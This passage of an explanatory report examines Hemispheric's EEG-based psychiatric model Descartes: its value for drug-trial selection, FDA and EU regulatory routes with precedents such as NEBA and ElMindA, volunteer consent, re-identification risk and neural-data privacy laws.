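Alto has also shifted its priorities away from EEG selection. Its lead drug is now ALTO-207, and patients must have a high depression score and two to five earlier treatment failures to enter that drug's trial.

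### Why drug companies may pay first

A selection test can be very valuable to a drug company even if it is too inaccurate for a clinic. A trial would need about 1,200 people to reliably detect sertraline's 8-point average advantage in EMBARC. Detecting the 30-point advantage in the upper half would take about 85 people, whom the company could find by screening 170. Even if the true advantage in that half were only 15 points, the trial would need about 330 people.

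Mistakes also do less harm in a trial. If the test wrongly excludes someone, the company can screen another volunteer, whereas the same mistake in a clinic might deny a patient a drug that would have worked. Drug companies can even use a prognostic sign, for example to leave out people who would probably recover on placebo, because their recovery would hide the drug's effect.

Companies can also start sooner, because they can include a new biomarker in a drug trial without first getting the FDA to qualify it formally, according to Khalsa and colleagues. The main drawback is a smaller market, since regulators may approve the drug only for the kind of patients who took part. Khalsa and colleagues also write that exploratory biomarkers from early trials have yet to prove useful in psychiatry's large final-stage trials. Etkin co-wrote the paper, so this criticism isn't coming from outsiders hostile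 to the idea.

### Subtypes and Hemispheric's evidence

Lalazar's planned biological subtypes would help doctors choose treatments only if patients with different subtypes respond differently to treatment. Doctors already use amyloid this way to guide treatment in Alzheimer's disease, but depression and PTSD have no such established target.

Lalazar told Calcalist that standard treatments often fall short because "each person's brain is unique, like a snowflake." This uniqueness also makes it harder to predict how a new patient will respond, because a model can do so only from earlier patients who resembled them. Hemispheric therefore needs to find similarities that matter for treatment.

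EEG may not be the best way to find them. *A Cognitive Biotype of Depression and Symptoms, Behavior Measures, Neural Circuits* studies a proposed subtype in 1,008 iSPOT-D patients using cognitive tests and symptoms, with brain scans for only 96 of them. Hemispheric's tablet games also produce cognitive scores, so the company should check whether the headset improves predictions beyond the games alone, because a clinic could do without it if it doesn't.

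Hemispheric appears to have published no results on treatment response. Littwin describes predicting it in the present tense, but Lalazar describes it as a future step. Recordings alone, even from 100,000 people, aren't enough, because the model also needs data on which treatment each patient then received and how they fared. The company hasn't said how many of its volunteers it followed in this way.

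Running its own trials would be expensive for Hemispheric. Alto had about $320 million at the end of September 2026, six times the total Hemispheric has raised. But a drug-company partner that is already assigning patients to a drug or placebo could add the 15-minute test before treatment begins. Hemispheric could then fix its predictions in advance and publish the four response rates.

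## What the law requires of the test and of the brain data

Even if a drug trial shows that Descartes can predict who will benefit from a treatment, Hemispheric will need the FDA's permission to sell the test to doctors. Hemispheric has presented Descartes to the leadership of the FDA's Center for Devices and Radiological Health, but the FDA decides only after a formal application. Companies often talk to the FDA before they apply to find out what evidence it will want.

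There seems to be no public FDA filing, clearance or registered clinical trial in Hemispheric's name. The FDA normally keeps applications confidential until it has decided on them, so Hemispheric could have one under review.

### Three routes to the American market

American law puts medical devices into three classes, from bandages in class I to pacemakers in class III. A new type of device starts in class III, whatever its actual risk. The FDA (2013) described the possible routes to market in its order on NEBA, an EEG test for ADHD:

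| Route | When a company can use it | What the company must show |
|---|---|---|
| 510(k) | A similar device is already legally on sale | The new device is "substantially equivalent" to the old one |
| De Novo | Nothing similar is on sale, and the risk is low or moderate | General rules, plus special ones for this type of device, are enough to make it safe and effective |
| Premarket approval | The device stays in class III | The device is safe and effective, usually on the evidence of its own clinical trials |

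The FDA "clears" devices by the first route and "approves" them only by the third. Journalists often ignore the difference. Mugglehead, for example, describes the 510(k) clearance of Universal Brain's dry headset as "official approval".

The regulatory route depends largely on the device's intended use, which is what the company claims it is for. The easiest claim is that a headset records EEG. *FDA Clears Cumulus Neuroscience EEG Device for At-Home Use*, in *24x7*, describes a dry headset that the FDA cleared to acquire, display and store recordings. *K254033 Ceribell Instant EEG Headset* shows that the FDA cleared Ceribell's headset in February 2026 after only 55 days. Hemispheric could also seek clearance for its headset first. That would be real progress, but it wouldn't mean the FDA had examined whether Descartes can recognise PTSD.

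Hemispheric wants to claim much more, since it intends Descartes to help with diagnosis, treatment choice and follow-up. The order on NEBA makes the first of these easier, because it created a category for EEG devices that help assess a psychiatric condition. Later devices of the same type can use the 510(k) route, as long as they meet the category's special requirements:

- The company must describe its software to the FDA in detail, including any secret algorithm.
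- It must report sensitivity, specificity and the predictive values of positive and negative results, measured in the setting where doctors will use the device.
- It must measure how well repeat tests agree.
- The design must include safeguards against using the device as a stand-alone diagnosis, and the label must warn against this.

To sell Descartes for use in primary care, Hemispheric would therefore need results from primary care, where most positive results are false alarms even when a test is fairly accurate. The FDA may also consider a 6-billion-parameter model too different from NEBA, which measures a single ratio, to count as the same type of device.

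Two of the company's other plans fit the category badly. Hemispheric hopes to define new biological subtypes of PTSD, but the category covers only conditions that doctors can already diagnose in some other valid way. The company also plans to predict which drug will work, but the category covers only the interpretation of a patient's condition. Each plan would probably need its own De Novo request, or premarket approval if the FDA decided that wrong answers were dangerous enough.

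The FDA took 19 months to decide on the De Novo request for NEBA, although the law gave it 120 days. Companies still use the route for new kinds of brain test. Medical Device Network reports that QuantalX Neuroscience used it for Delphi-MD, which uses an EEG cap to record the brain's response to magnetic pulses.

### What NEBA had to prove

NEBA compares the strength of two brain rhythms, theta (4 to 7 cycles per second) and beta (13 to 25), at one electrode on the top of the head. Earlier research had suggested that theta is unusually strong relative to beta in children with ADHD.

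The insurer's review BlueChoice's *Quantitative Electroencephalography as a Diagnostic Aid for Attention-Deficit Hyperactivity Disorder* describes the main study, which involved 275 children and adolescents at 13 American clinics. A clinician assessed each child, other researchers recorded the EEG without knowing the diagnosis, and a panel of three specialists reviewed the files and decided who really had ADHD:

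| | Panel diagnosed ADHD (130 children) | Panel did not (145 children) |
|---|---|---|
| Clinician alone diagnosed ADHD | 116 | 93 |
| Clinician and NEBA together indicated ADHD | 106 | 9 |

The clinicians alone agreed with the panel on 168 of the 275 children, or 61%. Adding NEBA raised this to 242, or 88%. The improvement came from the 93 children whom the clinicians had diagnosed with ADHD but the panel had not. Using NEBA would have corrected 85 of those diagnoses, but it would also have missed ten more of the children who the panel thought had ADHD.

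This is a large improvement only if one trusts the panel more than the clinicians. The panel never saw or spoke to the children, as The Carlat Report's *The New FDA-Approved EEG Test for ADHD* points out, and it lacked the parents' rating scales. Another 89 children joined the study but didn't complete it, and 67 of them, or 18% of everyone recruited, had incomplete EEG recordings. A test that fails on nearly a fifth of restless children is less useful than its accuracy on the others suggests. Hemispheric should likewise report how many of its 15-minute sessions produce no usable result.

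The 88% figure also seems to depend on letting a negative NEBA result overrule a clinician who has diagnosed ADHD. According to BlueChoice, the FDA's summary says a negative result can't do that. If doctors follow that rule, they lose most of the benefit shown in the table.

A later study, from 2020, calculated the theta/beta ratio in five ways for 608 children with ADHD and 158 without. None of the five versions separated the two groups, though the study didn't test NEBA's own method. BlueChoice found no study showing that children do better when doctors use NEBA, and it still classes the test as "not medically necessary". Hemispheric could face the same difficulty, because a device can satisfy the FDA by performing as its label describes, but an insurer wants evidence that patients benefit.

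### BrainScope and Prism

BrainScope One uses EEG to help doctors assess head injuries. The FDA classifies it as an "adjunctive" device, so like NEBA it supplements a doctor's examination. Its developers could compare the device's answers with CT scans, which show whether there is bleeding in the brain, but Hemispheric has no comparable check for depression. CT scans can't settle whether someone has a concussion, so they would help Hemispheric with only part of its work on head injuries.

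Prism, from the Israeli company GrayMatters Health, is closer to Hemispheric in subject because it is for PTSD, but it is a treatment. According to Israel Innovation Authority's *graymatters health ltd*, patients wear an EEG cap and learn to make agitated characters in a virtual office sit down by lowering a brain signal associated with PTSD. The signal is meant to estimate amygdala activity from the scalp, which makes Prism a precedent for reading deep structures indirectly. TrialX's *The Prism Conformity Trial for Post-Traumatic Stress Disorder in Adolescents* describes Prism as an addition to standard care.

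The early evidence for Prism was limited. In Veeva's *The PRISM Pilot Trial for Post Traumatic Stress Disorder*, all 87 participants knowingly received the treatment, and there was no comparison group. A controlled trial began only in May 2025, after the FDA had cleared Prism. Veeva's *A Study of a Novel EEG Neurofeedback System for PTSD Treatment* describes 250 participants randomly assigned to real or sham training. The organisers expect to finish collecting the main results in June 2027, according to BiotechHunter's *A Study of a Novel EEG Neurofeedback System for PTSD Treatment*.

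The clearance therefore doesn't establish that Prism's brain signal can diagnose PTSD, and it gives Hemispheric little help with a diagnostic claim. It does show that the FDA will sometimes clear a psychiatric EEG device before a controlled trial has finished.

### ElMindA, ten years after clearance

The closest precedent for Hemispheric as a business is ElMindA, an Israeli company founded in 2006. Its BNA system recorded EEG while people did tasks and compared the results with those of healthy people. In a profile by the Israel Innovation Authority, its research executive Ziv Peremen spoke of tools to "objectify brain processes" and of uses in concussion, depression, Parkinson's disease and Alzheimer's disease. The patient only had to wear an electrode cap for a few minutes. The system had been used at the Rio Olympics, and the company was tracking decline in older people in Florida.

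The FDA cleared BNA in July 2014 only for people aged 14 to 24 and a single task, listening for unusual tones, according to the summary in Innolitics' *BNA Analysis System*. Doctors could use BNA to compare a patient's responses with those of a reference group, but not as a stand-alone test. ElMindA used the 510(k) route, with three earlier EEG programs as precedents. The summary contains no figures for how accurately BNA recognises any disease.

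The clinical evidence in the summary is about repeatability. People took the test twice, about a week apart, and ElMindA calculated the range that should contain 95% of the differences between their two scores:

range = average difference ± 1.96 × standard deviation of the differences

For the size of the response to the target tones, the average difference was −5.65 points with a standard deviation of 21.97, which gives a range from −49 to +37. The other five measures had even wider ranges. The scores seem to run from 0 to 100, so a person who scored 60 one week could easily score 35 or 85 the next without any real change. A doctor could hardly use such a score to follow one patient's recovery, although it might still reveal differences between large groups.

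FDAnews' *FDA Clears Brain Analysis System* reported at the time that ElMindA's database would help identify and manage ADHD and concussion. In 2020 the company obtained a broader clearance, for people aged 12 to 85. The summary on Innolitics describes a reference database of more than 1,900 people and a repeatability study, again in healthy volunteers.

Neither clearance brought many customers. In 2019 ElMindA announced a joint venture to personalise medical cannabis, according to a list of headlines on Startupim. ElMindA later became Firefly Neuroscience, which went public by merging with WaveDancer in August 2024. That year, ten years after the first clearance, Firefly had revenue of $108,000 and spent $1.2 million on sales and marketing, Quartz reports. If all the revenue came from tests at $300 each, Firefly sold about one test a day.

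Sales have grown since then, mostly because Firefly bought another EEG company, Evoke Neuroscience, in spring 2025. TradingView's *Firefly Neuroscience 2025 10-K* gives revenue of $1.14 million for 2025, and finanzen.at's *Firefly Neuroscience zog Bilanz zum jüngsten Jahresviertel* (2026) gives $0.7 million for the third quarter of 2026. In November Firefly announced that use of Evoke's system for young people with attention problems had risen 373% in a year, but it didn't give the number of tests. Some doctors will evidently pay for EEG measurements, but the market is still tiny.

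ElMindA's history is some evidence that clearance is not the main obstacle to routine use for Hemispheric, although a single company can also fail because of bad management or bad luck. The FDA allowed ElMindA to tell doctors how unusual a patient's brain responses were, but doctors also need to know what to do about them. Hemispheric would be in a better position if it could show, for example, that veterans recover sooner when clinicians use its PTSD score to adjust their treatment.

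### When Hemispheric retrains the model

Hemispheric plans to keep collecting data, so it will probably want to retrain Descartes after the model goes on sale. A company normally needs a new clearance when it changes a device in a way that could significantly affect safety or accuracy. In 2018, BrainScope filed one 510(k) application for BrainScope One and another for what the FDA calls the "Modified BrainScope One".

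Since the end of 2022, American law has offered an alternative called a predetermined change control plan. In its original application, the company describes which changes it expects to make, how it will make and test them, and what risks they could bring. If the FDA accepts the plan, the company can make those changes without applying again.

Hemispheric's plan might, for example, allow the company to retrain its PTSD tool on new recordings from the same headset. The company would then have to test the new version on 400 people with PTSD and 400 with other disorders, none of them in the training data, and release it only if sensitivity and specificity both stayed above 85%. It couldn't use this plan to add a test for depression, because that would be a new intended use.

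Three problems would make such a plan harder to write for a foundation model:

- If the tools for six disorders share one pretrained model, retraining it changes all six. An update that improves the PTSD tool could make the Alzheimer's tool worse, so the company would have to retest each of them.
- If the company tries ten new versions on the same 800 people and keeps the best, part of its apparent improvement will be luck. It would need new test patients from time to time.
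- A patient's score could change because the model did. Suppose a veteran scores 62 in March and 54 in September, and Hemispheric retrained the model in June. The doctor can't tell how much of the fall is recovery unless the company also runs the March recording through the new version.

Descartes could also stay unchanged for years, as many medical devices do. That would make it simpler to regulate, but Hemispheric would lose some of the benefit of collecting more data.

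### European rules

In the European Union, Hemispheric would apply to a notified body, an organisation that governments authorise to inspect medical devices. The notified body checks the technical documents and clinical evidence before the company can put the CE mark on its product and sell it.

The EU's Medical Device Regulation puts software that informs diagnosis or treatment in class IIa or higher. The class rises to IIb if a wrong decision could seriously harm a patient's health, and to III if it could cause death or irreversible harm. A test that missed severe depression could contribute to a suicide, so Hemispheric can't assume its test will be in class IIa. As in the United States, much will depend on whether a clinician makes the final decision.

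The EU's AI Act adds duties for medical AI that a notified body must check, including human oversight, record-keeping and training data that represent the people who will use the system. The training data requirement is similar to what the neurologist Nirit Lev asked of Hemispheric. The duties were originally set to apply to such devices from August 2027, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them until August 2028. A month later, it also proposed simplifying the device rules.

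### What the volunteers agreed to

The law also covers the recordings that Hemispheric used to train Descartes. Littwin says in the Australian Jewish News article that the company paid its 100,000 volunteers, and Iran International reports that it at times recorded more than 1,000 people a week. Hemispheric doesn't seem to have published its consent form, the amount it paid, or the names of the ethics committees that reviewed the work.

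Zander Labs is more open about this. Its page for EEG volunteers in Germany and the Netherlands, *Join our lab experiment*, explains that people sign a consent form after a briefing and receive €50 within 14 days. Paying 100,000 volunteers at that rate would cost €5 million, roughly a tenth of what Hemispheric has raised. Paying volunteers is normal, but a sum that is small in Boston can be several days' wages in the Philippines. That makes it harder for a poor person to refuse, which an ethics committee would normally consider.

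If Hemispheric wants to use clinical studies from Israel or the Philippines to support its FDA application, FDA rules require it to show that the participants gave informed consent and that an independent ethics committee reviewed the research.

A signature alone wouldn't show what volunteers agreed to. Someone may be happy to help develop a test for Alzheimer's disease but not to help a drug company design its trials. Others might object to military research, a realistic concern because Hemispheric has received Israeli awards for work with both military and civilian uses. A good consent form would tell volunteers about these uses and what happens if they later change their minds.

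If a volunteer withdraws after the model has been trained, Hemispheric can delete the recording, but no one can simply subtract its effect on the model's 6 billion parameters. The reliable solution is to retrain the model without that recording. The company could do this for all withdrawals together at each planned retraining, and tell volunteers in advance how long that might take.

### Whether EEG can identify a person

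Companies often protect volunteers by removing names and other obvious identifiers. The headset maker Emotiv goes further and says in its *Privacy Policy* that EEG data on its own "does not and cannot identify you". Another neurotechnology company, Kernel, excludes de-identified data from the protections in its *User Services Privacy Policy*.

Emotiv's statement is too strong. Lin and colleagues recognised people from the outputs of EEG foundation models, and Schupp's team found brain responses that stayed almost the same from one week to the next. An EEG recording can therefore work somewhat like a fingerprint, even without a name attached. Someone who already has a named recording of a person, perhaps from a hospital, could look for a match in an unnamed collection.

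Finding one person among 100,000 is much harder than telling a few dozen apart. Suppose a matching program recognises the right person but also wrongly accepts one stranger in every 1,000. A search of the whole collection would also return about 100 strangers. But if the searcher knows that the volunteer is a woman in her forties who was recorded in Boston, and only 500 people fit that description, the expected number of false matches falls to 0.5. Removing names therefore protects people less if the files still contain age, sex and location.

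Hemispheric wants brain profiles that are unique and stable enough to guide a person's treatment, and such profiles may also be good enough to identify that person. The company could measure this risk by checking how often its model matches two visits by the same volunteer, and publish the result.

### Laws on neural data

Several governments have recently written rules specifically for brain data, while others rely on general privacy law. *Mind Your Mind* (2026), a guide from the European neuroscience organisation EBRAINS, names California, Colorado and Montana as American states with such laws. Connecticut has since added one.

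| Place | In force since | How it treats brain recordings |
|---|---|---|
| Colorado | August 2024 | Requires consent for neural data that a company uses, or intends to use, to identify people |
| California | January 2025 | Counts measurements of the nervous system as sensitive and lets people limit some uses |
| Montana | October 2025 | Extends its genetic privacy law, including its consent rules, to neural data |
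| Connecticut | July 2026 | Adds neural data to the sensitive data that require consent |
| Israel | August 2025 (latest major reform) | Has no special category for neural data, but gives health information extra protection |
| Philippines | 2012 | Has no special category for neural data, but treats health information as sensitive |

These laws probably give Hemispheric's volunteers less protection than the table suggests. Its American laboratory is in Massachusetts, which isn't one of the four states. Colorado's definition depends on the data being used for identification, while Hemispheric collects it to measure health. The state laws also contain broad exceptions for medical records that federal law already covers and for research conducted under recognised ethics rules. Lawmakers wrote these laws largely for consumer products, such as meditation headbands.

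In Israel and the Philippines, an EEG recording made to assess someone's brain health would presumably count as health information. The Philippine law makes an exception for some research intended to benefit the public. Whether that exception covers a private company training a commercial model is debatable.

UNESCO, the UN agency for education, science and culture, adopted a recommendation on the ethics of neurotechnology in November 2025. It calls for governments to protect neural data as sensitive, but it isn't binding. Of the three countries where Hemispheric recorded people, Israel left UNESCO at the end of 2018, the United States is due to leave at the end of December 2026, and the Philippines remains a member.

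The UNESCO recommendation covers more kinds of data than most of the laws. EBRAINS explains that it includes "indirect" neural data, such as eye movements or heart rate, when someone uses them to infer a person's mental state. The behaviour that Hemispheric records during its tablet games could also qualify. California's law excludes information inferred from non-neural data, so a prediction of depression based only on how someone plays a game would not count as neural data there.

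Companies can promise more than the law requires. Paradromics, which develops brain implants, says it treats neural signals as sensitive and gives research participants a separate consent document. Hemispheric could make a similar commitment for all its sites.

### Selling the model but keeping the data

Lalazar says Hemispheric doesn't sell data. That gives volunteers meaningful protection, because a drug company that receives only scores can't search the recordings for a particular person or use them for a new purpose.

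But a trained model can retain traces of individual recordings. In a membership inference attack, someone tries to find out whether a particular person's data was used to train a model. With a model that fills gaps in EEG, an attacker could hide parts of a person's recording and measure how well the model restores them. An unusually small error would suggest that the model was trained on that recording. If the attacker also knew that this part of the training data came only from people with PTSD, the result would reveal that person's diagnosis.

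The attacker would need the person's original recording and detailed access to the model, so the risk is small if customers can only upload a session and receive a score. The risk would grow if Hemispheric gave partners a copy of the model to adapt. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's privacy regulators, concluded in December 2024 that a model trained on personal data isn't automatically anonymous, and that developers have to show that extracting personal information from it is very unlikely.

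Lalazar's statement also doesn't cover what happens to new recordings. When a clinic tests a patient, Hemispheric might delete the recording, keep it for the patient's next visit or add it to the training data. Adding it to the training data would make every customer a source of data, and the patient might not realise it. The company says it wants to expand its data network, so patients should have a separate choice about training and be able to refuse it and still take the test.

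A promise not to sell data may not cover the sale of the company. Littwin has already sold one start-up to Apple, and ElMindA's recordings passed to Firefly when ElMindA changed its name and merged. Firefly Neuroscience (2026) is now building its own foundation model from more than 200,000 scans, presumably including some that ElMindA made years ago to study concussion or ageing. Hemispheric's volunteers would be better protected if their consent forms bound any future owner to the original terms.
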